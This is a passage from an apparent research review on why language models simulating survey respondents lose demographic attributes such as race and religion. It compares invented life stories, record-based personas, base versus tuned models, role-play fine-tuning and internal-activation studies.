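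Later work made the invented stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) has a base model answer a series of interview questions while another language model checks the answers for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for running surveys on such personas, uses questions from the American Voices Project. The resulting transcripts can therefore closely resemble those of Park and colleagues, with the same questions and similarly detailed lives, although these lives are invented.

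The difference matters most when the aim is to predict an individual. If a model writes a story from the engineer's four attributes, anything it adds is a guess based on those attributes. The story might give her a large pension when the real engineer has almost no savings. It may help a model make better use of the profile, but it can't provide new information about her. If she mentions her savings in an interview, the interview gives the model information that distinguishes her from other engineers of her age.

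Invented detail can still make a population more varied, as Yao found with life stories and opinions. In the LifeMem study, expanding each profile into an invented story beat the static profile on 11 of 12 combinations of model and measure. Using events from other people's lives beat it equally often, and neither method added a true fact about the person.

### Personas inferred from people's records

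Shopping histories and film reviews come from real people, but a model has to infer what those people are like. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from these records and from answers to other surveys. Claude also guessed each person's demographics. The researchers then used 30 personas to simulate each demographic group on five target surveys, and compared the results with those from a prompt that stated only the group's defining attribute, such as "You are Male".

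Personas based on reviews, shopping or other surveys beat this one-attribute prompt in only four of 30 comparisons. One reason was that Claude often guessed the demographics wrongly, so a persona based on a woman's records could represent men. For the three surveys with known demographics, the researchers sorted personas into groups by their true attributes. This improved results in all 12 comparisons, and the personas then beat the one-attribute prompt in six of them, up from one.

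Without the person's demographics, even many answers from the same survey weren't enough to outperform the one-attribute prompt. When Claude wrote personas from 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey, the average error on the remaining questions was 0.163, compared with 0.149 for the one-attribute prompt. The error fell to 0.134 when Claude also received the person's true demographics. This was lower than the one-attribute prompt's error in each of three random divisions of the questions, but by only 0.008 to 0.020. With 20% of the questions, the two methods were practically equal.

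Demographic facts can therefore still be useful alongside richer material, especially for assigning people to the right groups. But Lee and colleagues noticed that personas written with these facts tended to begin with a list of attributes and focus less on interests and habits. One opens with a 33-year-old Black man in the Northeast who works in education, while a persona based on behaviour alone begins with a moderate Democrat's voting record and views on public spending.

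Lee and colleagues' results look much less favourable to rich data than those of Park and colleagues, but the tests differ in two ways. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 condensed each record into a short persona before the simulation, which could have discarded useful answers, whereas Park and colleagues put the full interview or survey answers in the prompt. Lee and colleagues also measured only the overall opinions of groups, which one attribute already predicts reasonably well, so knowledge of individuals has less to add. They defined each group by a single attribute, so the study did not test whether data from real people would help more with intersectional profiles.

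## What training and internal activity show about lost attributes

Interviews and life histories give a model better material, but they don't explain why it drops an attribute that a short profile states plainly. The loss could begin when the model learns from text, or later, when developers train it to be an assistant. Researchers have looked for the cause by comparing versions of a model from before and after assistant training, and by recording activity inside models as they answer.

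### Race and religion lose out before assistant training

In the survey experiments, race and religion outweighed other attributes less often than their effect on real opinion justified. Assistant training is a plausible cause, because developers teach models to be careful with sensitive subjects. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both versions the same prompt, then also tested the tuned version in its usual chat format, to separate the effect of training from that of the format.

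A base model only continues text, so the shared prompt presented the task as an unfinished document. It described a database of survey records and showed two complete records, one on checking weather forecasts and one on commuting. It ended with the target group's record, which stopped where the answers should be.

The table shows, in percentage points, how often the model kept each attribute minus how often that attribute had the larger effect among people. The last row gives the smallest change from training that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

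| | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −10.8 | −5.3 |
| Change after assistant training | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Further change with chat format | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Smallest detectable change | 5.9 | 2.7 |

Assistant training therefore didn't create the deficits in this model. It's less certain that training left their size unchanged, because the smallest detectable changes are about half the size of the deficits. For race, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points, so training could have made the deficit a third larger or removed over 40% of it.

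The results for Mistral 7B are less conclusive because they cover two survey waves instead of 15. Its base version had a deficit of 7.3 points for race, and the smallest detectable change was 5.8. For religion, the deficit was 3.6 points and the smallest detectable change was 5.3, so the test could easily have missed the change even if training had removed the deficit completely.

When a profile had only one attribute, the Llama base model exaggerated the differences between groups. Its answers for different groups, such as different religions, were 0.19 to 0.23 apart on average, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 among people. Yet race and religion still lost influence when the profile included another attribute. The study doesn't report how often base models collapse overall, so it can't show whether they combine attributes better than tuned models do.

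### Training on fictional characters

One might expect extra role-play training to help a model use a profile. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with CoSER-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on characters from literature. They also compared Qwen3-32B with HER-32B, which was fine-tuned on role-play and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. To approximate HER-32B after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, they trained CoSER-Qwen-32B.

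The table adds two measures to coverage and complexity. "Options in use" is the effective number of answer options used on the personality test. It ranges from 1, when every character gives the same answer, to 5, when all five options are equally common. "Attributes mentioned" is the average share of self-introductions that state the character's gender, country, politics, age or class.

| | Coverage | Complexity | Options in use | Attributes mentioned |
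|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 60% |
| With fine-tuning | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 69% |
| With fine-tuning | 0.56 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 41% |
| With fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 65% |

Fine-tuning lowered all four measures in both models. Reinforcement learning then made the characters more varied, raising complexity and bringing both it and the range of options closer to the human values. But it reduced coverage further, so the characters reached fewer of the areas where real people's answers lie. Xiao and colleagues describe this as moving the population further from humans, which is true of coverage but not of complexity or the range of options.

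The narrowing also depends on the task. On the moral dilemmas, fine-tuning increased the effective number of options from 2.99 to 4.27 in Llama and from 1.83 to 1.95 in Qwen. On the personality test, CoSER-Llama-8B used only options 1, 3 and 5. Training on literary dialogue may have made the model worse at filling in questionnaires, which would lower its coverage even if its characters remained distinct in conversation. The drop in attributes mentioned is more direct evidence of lost attributes, though reinforcement learning largely reversed that drop in Qwen.

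All the starting models were already assistants, so these comparisons can't show whether the original assistant training caused persona collapse. CoSER-Qwen-32B is only a stand-in, and some of the change credited to reinforcement learning could come from differences in the fine-tuning. Written reasoning doesn't seem to cause the collapse. Turning it off in Qwen3-32B left coverage at 0.64 and raised complexity only from 5.1 to 6.0.

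### Uneven changes across 57 attributes

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* compared base and tuned versions of seven open models to measure separately how training changed each attribute's effect. Each prompt described a persona in one sentence, such as "You accept moderate risk", and asked for a choice between two options.

They measured an attribute's effect as a change in log odds. Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time as a risk-taker and 50% of the time as a cautious person. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their natural logarithms are 1.39 and 0, so the effect is 1.39. A rise from 80% to 94% would be about as large, because it also multiplies the odds by about four. Log odds make effects comparable even when the model already strongly prefers one option.

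After assistant training, the average effect ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, so training doesn't generally make models less responsive to personas. But it doesn't strengthen every attribute equally, and in OLMo-3 it weakened the effect of gender.

To find out how much this unevenness matters, the researchers tried to predict the effects after training from those before it. One method multiplied every effect by the same number, while another used a separate multiplier for each of 171 combinations of attribute and task. They fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

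Compared with a single multiplier, separate multipliers reduced the typical error by about 4% in OLMo-3 (from 1.054 to 1.010) and 3% in Qwen2.5 (from 3.204 to 3.113). The improvement wasn't significant in the other five models. The uneven changes are regular enough to help predict new answers in some models, but they improve the predictions only slightly.

Most of the unevenness seems to come from the first stage of assistant training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The evidence comes from intermediate versions of OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Tülu 3. In the first stage, a single multiplier for all the effects removed only 3 to 37% of the error from assuming no change. In the next stage, where the models learned from pairs of better and worse replies, it removed 69 to 78%. The two stages changed the effects in OLMo-3 by similar amounts, so at least in that model, smaller changes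 in the second stage don't fully explain the difference.

Multipliers borrowed from another model usually did worse than a single multiplier. Adjusting them more flexibly removed the significant losses but brought no significant gain.

The 57 attributes include religious affiliation but not race, so the study can't confirm where the race deficit comes from. However, a separate comparison with American survey data suggests that many errors about groups arise before assistant training. Base models got the direction of a difference between two groups right 54 to 70% of the time, and tuned models 57 to 70%, while guessing would get 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. Assistant training significantly changed accuracy only in Llama 3.1, where it helped.

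In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more strongly to personas matched human answers less well. Adjusting the confidence of each version's answers removed nearly all of this disadvantage, but it couldn't correct the direction of group differences, because lowering confidence shrinks a difference without reversing it.

### What carries over to a new wording

The researchers tested whether an attribute's effect is a stable property of a model or depends on the prompt. They changed the wording from a question to the persona ("Which option would you choose?") to a third-person request for the respondent's selection, then tried to predict each attribute's effect under the new wording from its effect under the old one.

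The table shows results for the tuned models. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than assuming attributes have no effect.

| | Old effects unchanged | One multiplier | Separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
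| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

Attributes didn't keep exactly the same influence under the new wording, since separate multipliers did significantly better than the unchanged effects in all six models. But much of each effect carried over. In Qwen3, the wording mainly changed the effects' overall strength, and a single multiplier corrected most of the error.

The pattern of changes caused by training was more fragile. Again in all six models, after rewording, relearning the multipliers that link a base model to its tuned version predicted better than reusing the old pattern and adjusting only its overall strength. In OLMo-3, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, the reused pattern predicted even worse than a single multiplier for everything. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt hurt predictions less, and the old pattern often remained useful.

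Multipliers learned with different templates had correlations of just 0.15 to 0.63 after the researchers subtracted their shared average, leaving only the differences between attributes. With the average included, the correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, which would have hidden the problem.

### One attribute inside a full profile

The same study tested whether effects learned from isolated attributes hold in long profiles. The researchers took generated profiles of people in five countries and either added one sentence about a trait or replaced one fact. In base models, the attribute kept only 2 to 10% of its isolated effect. If the risk-taker's effect of 1.39 shrank to 5% of its size, it would raise the chance of choosing option A from 50% to less than 52%.

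The isolated effects were also a poor guide to how training changes an attribute inside a profile. When the researchers added a trait to Qwen2.5's profiles, relearning the multipliers raised the prediction score by 0.127 compared with using a single multiplier, and also did better than reusing the pattern from isolated attributes. When they replaced a fact instead, relearning had no significant advantage in any model.

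The replacement test used only two to 20 profiles per attribute, and the effects were so small that rounding in the models' calculations mattered. Repeating the Qwen2.5 test at higher precision changed its replacement results, and the researchers didn't repeat the profile tests for the other models. The sharp loss of strength is therefore better established than any particular pattern of change.

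Another experiment tested a simple form of competition between two attributes. The researchers gave each persona a country (the United States or India) and a preference that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. They measured how much influence the country kept when the preference was relevant, compared with when it wasn't. Training lowered this relative influence in Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, raised it in Qwen3.5, and had no clear effect in OLMo-3 or Llama 3.1.

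### When internal states move closer together

Bhattacharyya and Singla looked for the loss in the activity of models' final layer while the models answered questions on subjects such as advertising and friendship. They found that personas' averaged activity becomes more alike as profiles gain attributes, and this also held in other models, including base versions. The table gives the average distance between personas.

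| | Age and gender | Plus education | Plus decision style | Plus background | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, tuned | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, tuned | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% |

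These numbers come from the paper's full results, and other parts of the paper don't match them. A figure caption gives 9.79 and 5.41 for richer profiles in the tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and the text gives the fall in base models as 20 to 30% instead of 23 to 35%.

Bhattacharyya and Singla conclude that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) amplifies the contraction. The percentages support this, but with all five attributes, the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama still have slightly larger distances than the base versions, and the two versions of Qwen 72B are almost equal. Distances in the tuned models fall further because they start much larger for age and gender. About 80% of their total fall comes when the prompt adds education.

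Shared text could explain part of the contraction. The researchers built each profile from fixed paragraphs, so two people with a PhD have exactly the same paragraph about their education. Suppose each attribute's paragraph contributes equally and independently to the average activity. As the number of attributes grows, each one has a smaller share, and the typical distance falls with the square root of the number:

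distance with five attributes ÷ distance with two = √(2/5) ≈ 0.63

This simple dilution would produce a fall of 37%, about as large as the biggest fall in the base models. It would also explain why longer descriptions of the same attributes didn't bring the personas closer, since each attribute's share stays the same. But dilution would produce a fall of only 18% when education is added, and the fall in the tuned models was 44 to 47%. Either something else adds to the fall in those models, or the paragraphs don't contribute equally. The study didn't test adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every profile, which would have helped separate dilution from interference between attributes.

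Two personas can also behave differently even when the distance between their average internal activity is small. For example, one persona's activity might be +1 on a question about advertising and −1 on one about friendship, while another's is the reverse. Both average 0, although they respond in opposite ways to both questions. Final-layer activity also reflects which words the model is about to write, so similar phrasing can make two personas' activity similar even if they disagree.

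One result suggests that the internal distance between personas is linked to behaviour. In the tuned Qwen 72B, this distance averaged 15.78 for personas built from the attribute combinations that best preserved human differences, and 5.88 for those built from unsuccessful combinations. The test used only ten personas of each kind, and the two groups had different attributes, so it can't show that greater distance caused the better results.

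### More neurons, but not better answers

Kamruzzaman and colleagues examined individual neurons, the units whose activity a model calculates as it processes text. They identified the ten most active neurons in every layer while each model rated a text, once with a one-attribute persona and once with no persona. They called a neuron specialised if it was on the list only with the persona. For example, if 60 of the 300 neurons on the persona's list were absent from the no-persona list, the specialised share would be 20%.

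They tested the idea that a larger specialised share means the model uses the attribute more and will agree better with people. Across all 25 combinations of model and task, 12 correlations between the share and agreement were positive and 13 were negative. For toxicity ratings, the correlation was 0.74 in Llama and 0.77 in Qwen. For sentiment, it was −0.89 in Gemma and −0.73 in Mistral, meaning that attributes that activated more new neurons tended to produce worse agreement.

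DeepSeek-R1 7B activated the most specialised neurons, yet its answers usually agreed most closely with people's when the prompt gave no attributes. The researchers warn that this could be a side effect of its training on a larger model's written reasoning.

Neurons can also become newly active for reasons unrelated to the persona's views. The persona prompts worded the question differently, and if that changed the answer's wording, it could have changed which neurons were most active. The study measured associations and didn't switch neurons off to see whether the persona's influence disappeared. The results show that the amount of new activity is a poor guide to whether a persona will help, but they don't identify where an attribute gets lost.

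### Which causes have support

The evidence on training best supports the conclusion that the race deficit in Llama 3.1 8B arises before assistant training. Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that it reflects norms in the text models learn from, but they didn't analyse that text, so this remains a conjecture. They don't extend it to closed models such as GPT-5.5.

The researchers tested whether memorised survey results could cause attribute collapse. Published tables give results for single groups but rarely for combinations, so a model might answer for Black Republicans by repeating what it remembers about Republicans. If so, collapse should be most common where the model's single-attribute estimates are most accurate. But for GPT-4o-mini, a single attribute won nearly the same share of contests at each of three levels of accuracy (78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%), which counts against memorisation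 as the main cause.

Later training can still affect the loss of attributes. It appears to affect some attributes more than others, with the strongest evidence coming from OLMo-3, and role-play fine-tuning narrowed personality answers in both models tested. Neither finding shows that assistant training caused the original loss. Attributes may plausibly also interfere with one another inside the model, but the contraction of averaged activity isn't enough to establish this.

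Researchers do not yet know whether a lost attribute is missing from the model's internal activity or present but outweighed. They could test this by training a classifier to detect race from the model's activity as it answers as a Black Republican. If the classifier succeeded, they could strengthen that part of the activity and check whether the answers moved closer to those of real Black Republicans.
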